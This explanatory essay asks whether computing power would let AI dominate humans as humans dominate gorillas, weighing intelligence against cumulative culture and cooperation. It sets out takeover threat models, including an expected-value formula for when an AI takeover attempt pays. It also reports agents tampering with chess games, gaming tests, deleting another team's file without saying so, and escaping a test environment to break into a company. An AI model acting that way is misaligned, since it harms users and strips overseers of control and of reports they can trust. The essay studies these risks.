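# What made humans dominant, and whether computing power would let an AI take over

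## The question and its terms

Humans dominate the other animals on Earth. The survival of gorillas, for example, depends more on what people decide about forests, hunting and reserves than on what the gorillas do. The usual explanation is that humans are smarter, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to warn that machines more intelligent than humans might come to decide the fate of humans in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the gorilla comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he traced human dominance to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a lecture that he expected machines to "take control" at some stage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022).

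A rival explanation is that humans, who are not very formidable individually, became powerful through knowledge accumulated over many generations, tools, and cooperation in large groups. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in a passage from *Sapiens* quoted by the website Farnam Street, credits the human ability to cooperate flexibly "with countless numbers of strangers". If he is right, a machine with a great deal of computing power and nothing else might be about as powerful as a clever person alone in a forest.

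The AI systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models that produce text, computer code, images and plans on request. They increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. As of December, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to settle for decades, though their abilities remain uneven. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, found growing evidence of abilities relevant to escaping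 human control but judged them still insufficient.

### From gorillas to computing power

Applied to AI, the gorilla comparison becomes a claim in three steps:

1. Intelligence gave humans their power over other species.
2. Compute, meaning the amount of calculation a system uses, gives AI systems intelligence.
3. So an AI system with enough compute would gain power over humans.

The steps come from different sources. Russell reasons that our intelligence gives us power over the world and other species, that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that we will therefore have to keep power over entities more powerful than ourselves. His reasoning does not involve compute. The middle step, from compute to intelligence, comes from the AI industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm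 of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 100 units to 1,000 adds only as much as going from 10 to 100.

Step 3 also makes two assumptions that the first two steps don't establish. It assumes that intelligence would give a machine the same kind of advantage over humans that it gave humans over other animals, and that the machine would have a reason to use its intelligence that way. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

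Those who credit culture for human dominance dispute step 1. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, attributes human success to shared and accumulated discoveries rather than to individual intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more control over their surroundings, and attribute the difference to knowledge and technology. Bostrom, on the other side, also gives culture a role. He writes that relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, and that later on "more people meant more ideas". Both camps could accept this whole account, but they disagree about which part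 of it best explains human dominance, and that matters a good deal when the account starts from a computer instead of a brain.

People in both camps doubt step 2. Russell, who takes the danger seriously, thought in 2022 that it was overly optimistic to expect more data or computing power to be enough for general-purpose AI, though he had in mind language systems far weaker than those of 2026. Kapoor, in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, also denied that current systems were technically on track to general intelligence. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts diminishing returns to compute, whether developers spend it on training a model or on running it. Altman's logarithm also implies diminishing returns, so the main disagreement is over how much each further gain is worth. Altman holds that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster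 than exponentially, so paying ten times as much for the next one still makes sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute step 3. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their account, capability can lead to power, and power to loss of control, but they think people who fear superintelligence have given up too early on preventing the first of these, because humans and their institutions can decline to give power to a capable system. Defenders of the three-step claim reply that a capable enough system would not need anyone to give it power.

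### What the words mean

*Compute* is counted in arithmetic operations, such as adding two numbers. *Training compute* is the calculation that developers use once to create an AI model, and *inference compute* is the calculation needed each time the finished model runs. Training is like a doctor's years at medical school, and inference is like the minutes she gives each patient. But developers can copy a trained model, so a single education supplies as many doctors as there are computers to run them. The compute available for inference therefore determines how many copies can work at once and how long each can think. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes how a model can use longer thinking to generate many candidate solutions and pick the best, or to work through intermediate steps.

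*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) relates training compute to inference compute using four quantities: *N*, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); *D*, the amount of training data; *d*, the number of questions users put to the model; and *I*, the number of inference steps per question. The main phase of training takes compute proportional to *N* × *D*, and use takes compute proportional to *d* × *N* × *I*. Because *N* appears in both, a bigger model takes more compute to train and more on every run. If developers increase the model's size and its data in the same proportion, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the parameters, and each run takes about 3.2 times as much compute. Letting the model think longer raises *I* without changing the compute used in training. For the leading language models, inference often takes substantially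 more compute than training did, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

*Intelligence* here means the ability of one mind to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, apart from the knowledge and tools it has been given. If two people play a card game that is new to both, and one works out a good strategy in ten minutes while the other needs all evening, the first is more intelligent in this sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the word as a label for a loose cluster of abilities. Russell warns against placing AI on a single scale, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Häggström (2021), who defends the worry about AI, discusses an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that one premise of the standard argument for AI catastrophe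 concerns general intelligence and another concerns instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at finding means to a fixed end. The argument fails if it switches between the two meanings. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because training on text gives them knowledge and reasoning ability together, and nobody can cleanly separate the two.

*Power* is the ability to change the world, or what others do, in line with one's goals. A landlord who can raise the rent has power over a tenant, whichever of them is smarter. Definitions differ on whether power involves a contest. Narayanan and Kapoor define it as the ability to modify one's environment, which even a beaver has to some degree. Russell defines it as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Russell's definition is the relevant one for a takeover, because people would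 try to stop the AI.

Much human power comes through *affordances*: the rights, access, money and positions that a society grants an actor. For example, a company's treasurer can authorize a million-dollar transfer, but an equally bright colleague without signing authority cannot. Grace notes that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or listen to them.

A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses its actions because they help bring about some outcome, as a traveller does when her train doesn't arrive and she looks for a bus. *AI takeover* means that artificial agents of this kind gain control of humanity's future against human wishes, suddenly or gradually. Similarly, a founder can lose control of a company in a single boardroom vote, or by leaving so many decisions to a manager that she no longer understands the business well enough to overrule him. The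 Singapore Consensus covers both routes under the broader term "loss of control", which includes people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Definitions can also specify how permanent the loss must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a standard from the International AI Safety Report under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, so a rogue program that an engineer can switch off the next morning would not count.

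*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. A loaf of bread depends on domesticated wheat, milling, yeast and ovens, and no baker worked out all of these. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams contrasts chimpanzees, who fished for termites with twigs ten thousand years ago and still do, with humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft in that time. Chimpanzees do have culture, but it does not accumulate in anything like the same way.

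A *collective brain* is a population seen as one problem-solver, whose output depends on its size and on how well its members are connected. If someone in an office finds a quick way to fix the accounts software, their colleagues soon learn it, but an office that never talks to theirs has to find it independently. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in remarks that appear in Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence already exists in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. On that view, an AI system would have to outdo an opponent that is already far more capable than any one human.

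### Three questions that people run together

Evidence from fossils, apes, children and isolated societies bears on what made humans dominant. What would make an AI system dominant is a separate question, because the system would act in a world that humans have already filled with libraries, banks, laboratories and power stations. Writers often assume, rather than argue, that the two questions must have similar answers or that they need not have them.

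Flight shows why the assumption is risky in both directions. Someone who had studied only birds would have wrongly expected aeroplanes to flap, but an engineer who ignored the fact that both need lift would not have built one that flew. Similarly, culture could have made humans dominant even if an AI system would not need thousands of years of it, since the system can read what humans wrote down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at extracting information from the shared stock of human knowledge. It is also possible that better brains made humans dominant over gorillas, but that better artificial brains would achieve much less against opponents who have armies, laws and AI tools of their own. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas humans control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them.

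### What "the key variable" could mean

Someone who calls compute, intelligence or culture the key variable in dominance may mean that it is *necessary*, so that dominance does not happen without it. Compute is almost trivially necessary for an AI takeover, because no AI system runs without it, but so is electricity. The claim becomes interesting only when it specifies how much compute a takeover needs. If the amount were very large, whoever controls the biggest data centres could prevent a takeover.

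The claim that compute is *sufficient* is much bolder. It means that enough compute would bring an AI system power, whatever else the system lacked at the start. Intelligence does not look sufficient among animals in general. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as Carlsmith observes, but have never controlled what happens to mice. A defender can answer that chimpanzees fall below some threshold. The claim also depends on whether "sufficient" means sufficient anywhere or only in the world as it is now. A rich person who cannot lay a brick can still get a house, because builders exist and take money. An AI system might similarly use compute to obtain knowledge, tools and allies, which it would still need. We have to examine each source of human power separately, since a system might easily acquire a library's worth of knowledge and still fail to acquire a legal right or a loyal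 ally.

The weakest useful reading is that compute is the *best predictor* of who wins. In many football leagues the wage bill predicts the final table rather well, although rich clubs are sometimes relegated. Supporting such a claim takes many cases, and humans against gorillas is only one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and looks for other cases, such as chimpanzees and the leopards that live alongside them and fairly often kill them.

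A factor also predicts success only if the contestants differ in it. Every chess player needs oxygen, so access to oxygen does not predict who wins. Two citizens of the same country can draw on much the same stock of knowledge, so that stock cannot explain why one outdoes the other, even if it explains almost entirely why both have more power than a Stone Age person. Humans and gorillas differ in both their brains and their accumulated culture, so comparing only these two species cannot separate the effects.

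## The argument that a capable agent with goals and much compute is dangerous

People rarely bear gorillas any ill will. They cut down forest because they want timber and farmland, and the gorillas lose their habitat. Likewise, the argument that AI could endanger humans doesn't require a machine that hates anyone. It has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will be agents with goals.
2. Their goals will differ from what people want.
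3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown.
4. The agents will be able enough to gain resources and avoid shutdown even when people try to stop them.

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Compute matters mainly to premise 4, so the argument does not apply to a very large computer that pursues no goals.

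### The four premises

People usually expect AI systems to have goals for commercial reasons. A customer can give a goal-directed system an objective and leave the planning to it, whereas someone has to work out what to do with a tool. Grace accepts that this favours some goal-directedness but doubts that it favours the dangerous kind. The most alarming scenarios involve a *utility maximiser*, an agent that always takes whichever action scores highest on one fixed measure of value. A household robot could instead run on a vast number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Grace expects that such a robot could tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. Employers also often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company by unforeseen means.

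Premise 2 rests partly on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have any final goal. In his example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The thesis implies only that bad goals are possible. Defenders argue that they are also likely, because human values are too numerous and too tacit for anyone to write down. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that had to maximise human happiness and measured it by counting smiles. The easiest way to raise the count would be to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recounts both examples before rejecting the argument they support.

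Grace thinks the difficulty of writing down values matters less for systems that learn from examples. Image generators learned what faces look like without leaving out the nose. The learned values would still differ somewhat from human ones, and nobody knows how small the difference must be to be safe.

Premise 3 is instrumental convergence. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy them both, but each project needs energy, so they may end up fighting over it. Staying switched on is just as widely useful, since a machine can't make paperclips once someone unplugs it. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI system is unlikely to care about them even slightly. If so, a sufficiently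 powerful system would have no lasting reason to keep people around as workers or trading partners.

Defenders of premise 4 point out that the human brain is far from any physical limit, and Carlsmith gives the figures. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections between them. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at no more than a few hundred metres a second. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. A modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

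These figures compare parts, and fast parts don't guarantee a good mind. The processor in an old pocket calculator, for example, runs through cycles much faster than a neuron fires. The power comparison may equally show how much thinking a brain gets from each watt. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that human ability is the most that physics allows. How much a better mind could achieve varies by task. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

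### Carlsmith's version

Carlsmith turns the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070, and judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also plan towards objectives and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
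2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
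6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 he put the probability that all the claims are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest disagreements about the individual claims can change this estimate considerably. With six claims, raising the probability of each from 60% to 70% raises the combined probability from about 5% to about 12%.

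Carlsmith's argument does not rely on utility maximisation, so showing that perfect maximisers cannot exist does not refute it. In his account, a power-seeking agent is dangerous because it would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Grace objects that the same reasoning seems to imply that corporations are dangerous too. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people generally keep the resulting problems under control. Carlsmith replies that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, which would not be true of a company made up entirely of machines.

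### When takeover would pay

An agent could have alien goals, understand the uses of power and still do better by cooperating. Let *W* be the value to the agent of a successful takeover, *L* the value of a failed attempt, *C* the value of cooperating with people, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The agent gains by trying if

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

which, as long as winning is better than losing, is the same as

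*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and cooperating 0.6, the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 0.6. Other values give very different thresholds:

| Situation | *W* | *L* | *C* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation gives the agent nearly all it wants | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cooperation gives it almost nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
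| Failure costs it little | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Failure is much worse | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Grace argues that takeover isn't worth attempting for most goals. She would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe might help a little if it took no effort, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that she finds the idea laughable. For a goal like hers, *C* is close to *W*, so only near-certain success would justify an attempt. The resources an attempt uses raise the threshold further. If it uses up 0.1 whatever the outcome, the threshold in the starting case rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

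Her objection is weaker for goals that have no natural stopping point. A paperclip maximiser that runs one factory makes a tiny fraction of the paperclips it could make with the whole planet's resources, so *C* is close to zero and even a small chance of success is worth taking. The objection also depends on *p* staying low. In the starting case, an agent that cooperates while its chance is 0.1 would switch sides at 0.7 without any change in its goals, so a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Grace agrees that takeover would probably be easier for an AI system than for her, and says that how much easier is an empirical question. An agent also has less to gain from cooperating if it expects people to replace it next year.

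Grace also argues that an agent with short-term goals has no reason to take over. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her should not spend her time gathering resources to get better at chess. To apply the formula, suppose a takeover would take five years and the agent values an outcome half as much for each year it has to wait. Success is then worth only 1/32 today, or about 0.03. If cooperation is worth 0.6 immediately and failure is worth nothing, the attempt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

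That is a good reason not to expect takeover attempts from agents whose goals really are short-term, but such agents might still try to seize resources on a smaller scale. An agent with an hour to finish a job might gain from extra computing capacity that it could get in a minute. Grace notes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years ahead, so the commercial incentive to train very long-term goals may be limited. But a horizon of ten years would be enough for a takeover that took five.

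### Heylighen's objection

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks language models are not agents of this kind. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and grow, and competition for resources gave social animals a drive for dominance. A language model does not rebuild itself in this way. Its users supply the goal in a prompt, and the data centre's staff keep the electricity on. If the power failed, the model would simply stop. People also select AI systems for usefulness, which in Heylighen's view makes the systems submissive and inclined to flatter.

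He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together. A model learns to predict the next words in human writing, which reflects people's values as well as their knowledge. If a user asks it to complete "Killing innocent people is", it picks a continuation that a person might plausibly write, which will almost certainly not be "OK".

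Heylighen thinks plans work in the same way. A model asked to maximise paperclip production will look for machinery and materials, and might even devise new molecular techniques. It will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Each intermediate step has to fit the common sense the model has learned, as well as serve the final goal.

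A developer could still try to force a system to pursue one goal and disregard everything else. Heylighen answers that such a system would run into the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In the physical world, there is no limit to what could happen next. An agent determined to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, floods, software bugs and meteorites, as well as every human being. It would also have to work out how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a rust problem.

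Even a computer that used every particle in the universe could not complete the search, and Heylighen separately expects extra compute to bring diminishing returns on real-world problems. Animals cope because many partial and conflicting values direct their attention, and language models do so because they have absorbed human values. In his view, a developer who suppressed those values in favour of a single goal would also make the system less intelligent.

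### Replies to Heylighen

While an agent is working on a task, it has the same reasons to want resources whether its goal came from a prompt or from evolution. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't depend on an inborn will to live. Carlsmith's hypothesis covers any suitably strategic planner, wherever its objectives came from.

Goals can come from training as well as from prompts. Developers now train agents on long tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Thaman (2026) notes in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that companies increasingly deploy tool-using agents of this kind in coding assistants, research tools and autonomous systems. Training on many long tasks gives a system practice at getting past obstacles, and staying switched on matters more in a job that lasts days than in a single answer. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement learning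 as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution.

This training also weakens Heylighen's point about values. Text prediction favours the step that a person would plausibly write next, while reinforcement learning favours whatever works. NIST, the US standards agency, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Heylighen concedes a similar point, that stronger pressure to maximise one value makes a system more likely to exploit loopholes.

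Chess is a poor example of the frame problem, because machines reached world-champion level in 1997 without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. An agent in a contest needs a better plan than its opponents, who cannot search every possibility either. Grace agrees with Heylighen that perfect utility maximisation is uncomputable, but concludes that every real goal-directed system is an imperfect maximiser. Humans are too, and she finds them close enough to the ideal to be alarming.

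Heylighen could answer that chess programs have good rules of thumb only for chess, and that general-purpose ones come with human values. The disagreement is then about whether training for success can remove some of those values while keeping the competence.

### How often current agents cheat

Tests of current agents offer some evidence on this by measuring how often an agent breaks the rules when doing so would let it succeed. One common form of rule-breaking is *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work properly.

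In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Honest play was hopeless, so in the takeover formula *C* was no higher than *L*, and cheating was worthwhile if it had any chance of success. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the models would do if honest work could succeed.

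The security startup Gray Swan tests agents on more ordinary jobs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

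| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but chance cannot plausibly explain the whole range. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating does not simply rise with ability.

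The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models cheated without being prompted to. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates on cybersecurity tasks from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. It thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and need not involve a human-like intention to deceive. The tasks also matter. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

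The higher rates are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's claim that learned norms guide every step, since human writing generally condemns cheating too. He could still be right about human flesh and paperclips, because people condemn killing far more strongly than cheating on a test, and training may well leave the stronger norm intact.

### Why cheating is not yet power-seeking

An agent that sought power in the sense of premise 3 would gather more access, money or computing capacity than its current job required, or keep them after the job ended. The agent that deleted another team's file gained nothing it could use later. Much of the misbehaviour that users report looks like overeagerness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorized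 access and 0.7% as self-modification.

An agent that fails at cheating in a test is also often no worse off than if it had failed honestly, whereas a failed takeover could ruin everything it was trying to achieve. Frequent cheating in tests is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave when it has much to lose.

Some incidents come closer to power-seeking. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Their goal was only a test score, but they gained access to someone else's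 computers to pursue it, much as instrumental convergence predicts.

Cheating can also carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round without seeing an example. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The study *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used a dataset of 8,993 tasks to test whether training on low-harm cheats leads to cheating where the stakes are high, and found that the behaviour generalises.

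Both studies measured cheating on tasks. According to Faisal, Anthropic's research from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misalignment. If those kinds come to include gathering resources that no task requires, premise 3 will have much more direct support.

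## The argument that human power came from shared knowledge, tools and cooperation

The argument that AI is dangerous owes much of its appeal to the gorilla comparison. Several writers think the comparison is wrong about how humans became powerful. Grace thinks it fails to separate what one mind can do from what a society can do. Levy (2016), in the philosophy paper *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that intelligence is only part of what made humans successful. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, think it makes an AI's human opponents look weaker than they would be, because people can use AI too.

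### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a modern American of average ability. Fetching water could take Alice a day of hard work, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from overseas. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but mainly the intelligence of other people, who shared and accumulated their discoveries. Bob also has better ways to coordinate with others, such as banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas Alice might occasionally go to a big trading meeting of several tribes.

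An AI system with human-level intelligence and nothing else would therefore do about as well as Alice. Grace says human intelligence alone yields "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She thinks being clever changes less than one might expect even within a rich society, where geniuses live much like people of average intelligence because both buy from the same stock of technology. Someone twice as clever as anyone else gets a larger share of what the society already makes, but not phones that are twice as good.

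The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that anyone who expects an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to produce even better weapons is off by a factor of about 100,000. If the project took three years, it required 300,000 person-years of work, and a mind that worked ten times as fast as a person would need 30,000 years to do it alone.

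But an AI system need not work alone. A hundred thousand copies of a model that each matched one worker could do the thinking in three years, though not the physical work of building the plants. Grace allows for this, saying that the outcome probably depends on how much thinking the AI systems do in total. They probably can't take over the world if together they slightly outdo von Neumann, but they probably can if they are as capable as a million human civilisations. Between those extremes, the outcome she describes depends on quantities, and inference compute is one of the main ones.

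Some achievements also depend more on the best individual than on the number of people. If several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, humanity as a whole can't solve a ten. The first AI system to solve one would be only slightly better than the best person, but on that measure it would have overtaken all of society. Grace put this example in a footnote in 2022, but it deserves more weight now that AI systems have proved results that specialists had failed to prove for decades. It is less clear how much power such results bring, since everyone can use a published proof.

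### Intelligence without culture

Levy distinguishes intelligence, the problem-solving ability that people have because of their brains, from intellectual mastery, which is roughly the ability to understand the world well enough to change it. He considers human intelligence impressive, but not much more so than that of gorillas or baboons. In his view, intelligence is necessary for mastery but not sufficient, and culture supplies the rest. The timing supports this, since human mastery has grown greatly in the last 50,000 years or so, while intelligence has probably grown much less since the species appeared about 200,000 years ago. Levy also cites well-equipped explorers who died in places where local people knew how to live.

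Levy calls the opposing view the Martian model, after the novel and film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning. He thinks the model is attractive but false, and that it makes people too ready to assume that a superintelligent machine would have superhuman power. He accepts, though, that such a machine might outcompete humans by a route they never took, just as humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly.

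A machine might need culture less than people do. Culture helps humans partly by making up for poor individual reasoning. People look for evidence for their own theories and overlook evidence against them, and science compensates by letting rivals criticise each other's work. Engineers could perhaps build a machine without this bias. Levy doubts that removing it would always help, because a group whose members stubbornly defend different views may explore the options more thoroughly than a group of dispassionate reasoners.

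He also doubts that faster processors would make mental shortcuts unnecessary. When someone decides where to eat, the price, the distance, the weather and even the phase of the moon could bear on the choice, and each consideration leads to more. Even a very fast mind needs some way to stop adding considerations. This argument resembles Heylighen's about the frame problem and is open to the same reply.

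Levy quotes the cultural evolution researchers Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who hold that imitation is useful when the environment is neither too stable nor too variable. If the world changes very quickly, old solutions go out of date and working out new ones is better than imitation. A world with advanced AI might well change that quickly. Levy answers that the internet also helps people spread new solutions faster, though they still need time to learn them.

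He concludes that an AI system that relied on processing power alone would be unlikely to outcompete humans intellectually. But he sees nothing to stop AI systems from acquiring culture, and thinks they might even find better ways of accumulating it. If they did, he hopes they would still value people as a source of diverse ideas.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" from the debate and focus on power, which they argue humans have always gained through tools. A modern person who can help alter the planet's climate is in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with an ancestor without technology, so human ability has no fixed level for a machine to pass. Each advance in AI also gives people a better tool, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

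They make an exception for tasks where speed decides the outcome. In chess, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. But they think few important tasks are like chess, and they have based predictions about forecasting and persuasion on that view. When a task requires superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

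Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that there was no particular reason for evolution on the African savanna to bring human ability to its maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that he had missed their point. They use "human ability" to mean what trained people can do with modern tools, which improves as the tools do.

That answers Alexander, but a harder problem is that an AI system's abilities add to human power only while people control the system. An army, similarly, adds to a general's power only while it obeys him. Counting AI systems' abilities as their users' own therefore can't answer the worry that the systems might stop doing what their users want, because it assumes that the systems will stay under control.

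Grace makes a similar comparison between AI agents and people with AI tools. In late 2022, an art-making agent would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with the tools of 2022. She expects agents to have the biggest advantage in brief, fast tasks. Similarly, someone who can multiply in her head may buy cheaper groceries but has little advantage in a large financial decision, for which anyone would use a calculator. A commenter on Grace's post replied that if AI is better than humans, two AI systems will beat a human with one AI system. Chess shows that this can happen, and the disagreement is over how many important tasks resemble chess.

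Grace's argument would fail if AI systems together did as much thinking as a society, Levy's if they learned human culture and added to it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's if people could not rely on the AI they used.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

Some researchers in evolutionary science give reasoning a much larger part in human success. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker develops an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals evolve ways round these defences over many generations. Humans can reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or work out how to remove a plant's poison within one lifetime. The prey and the plants can respond only by evolving, which gives humans a large advantage.

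Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon. They recognise an occupied armadillo burrow by a cloud of insects at the entrance, fill it with smoke from burning termite nests, and seal the other entrances when smoke comes out of them. On one hunt they dug several holes without finding the animal. A hunter then tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so the others could hear the knot through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. The hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

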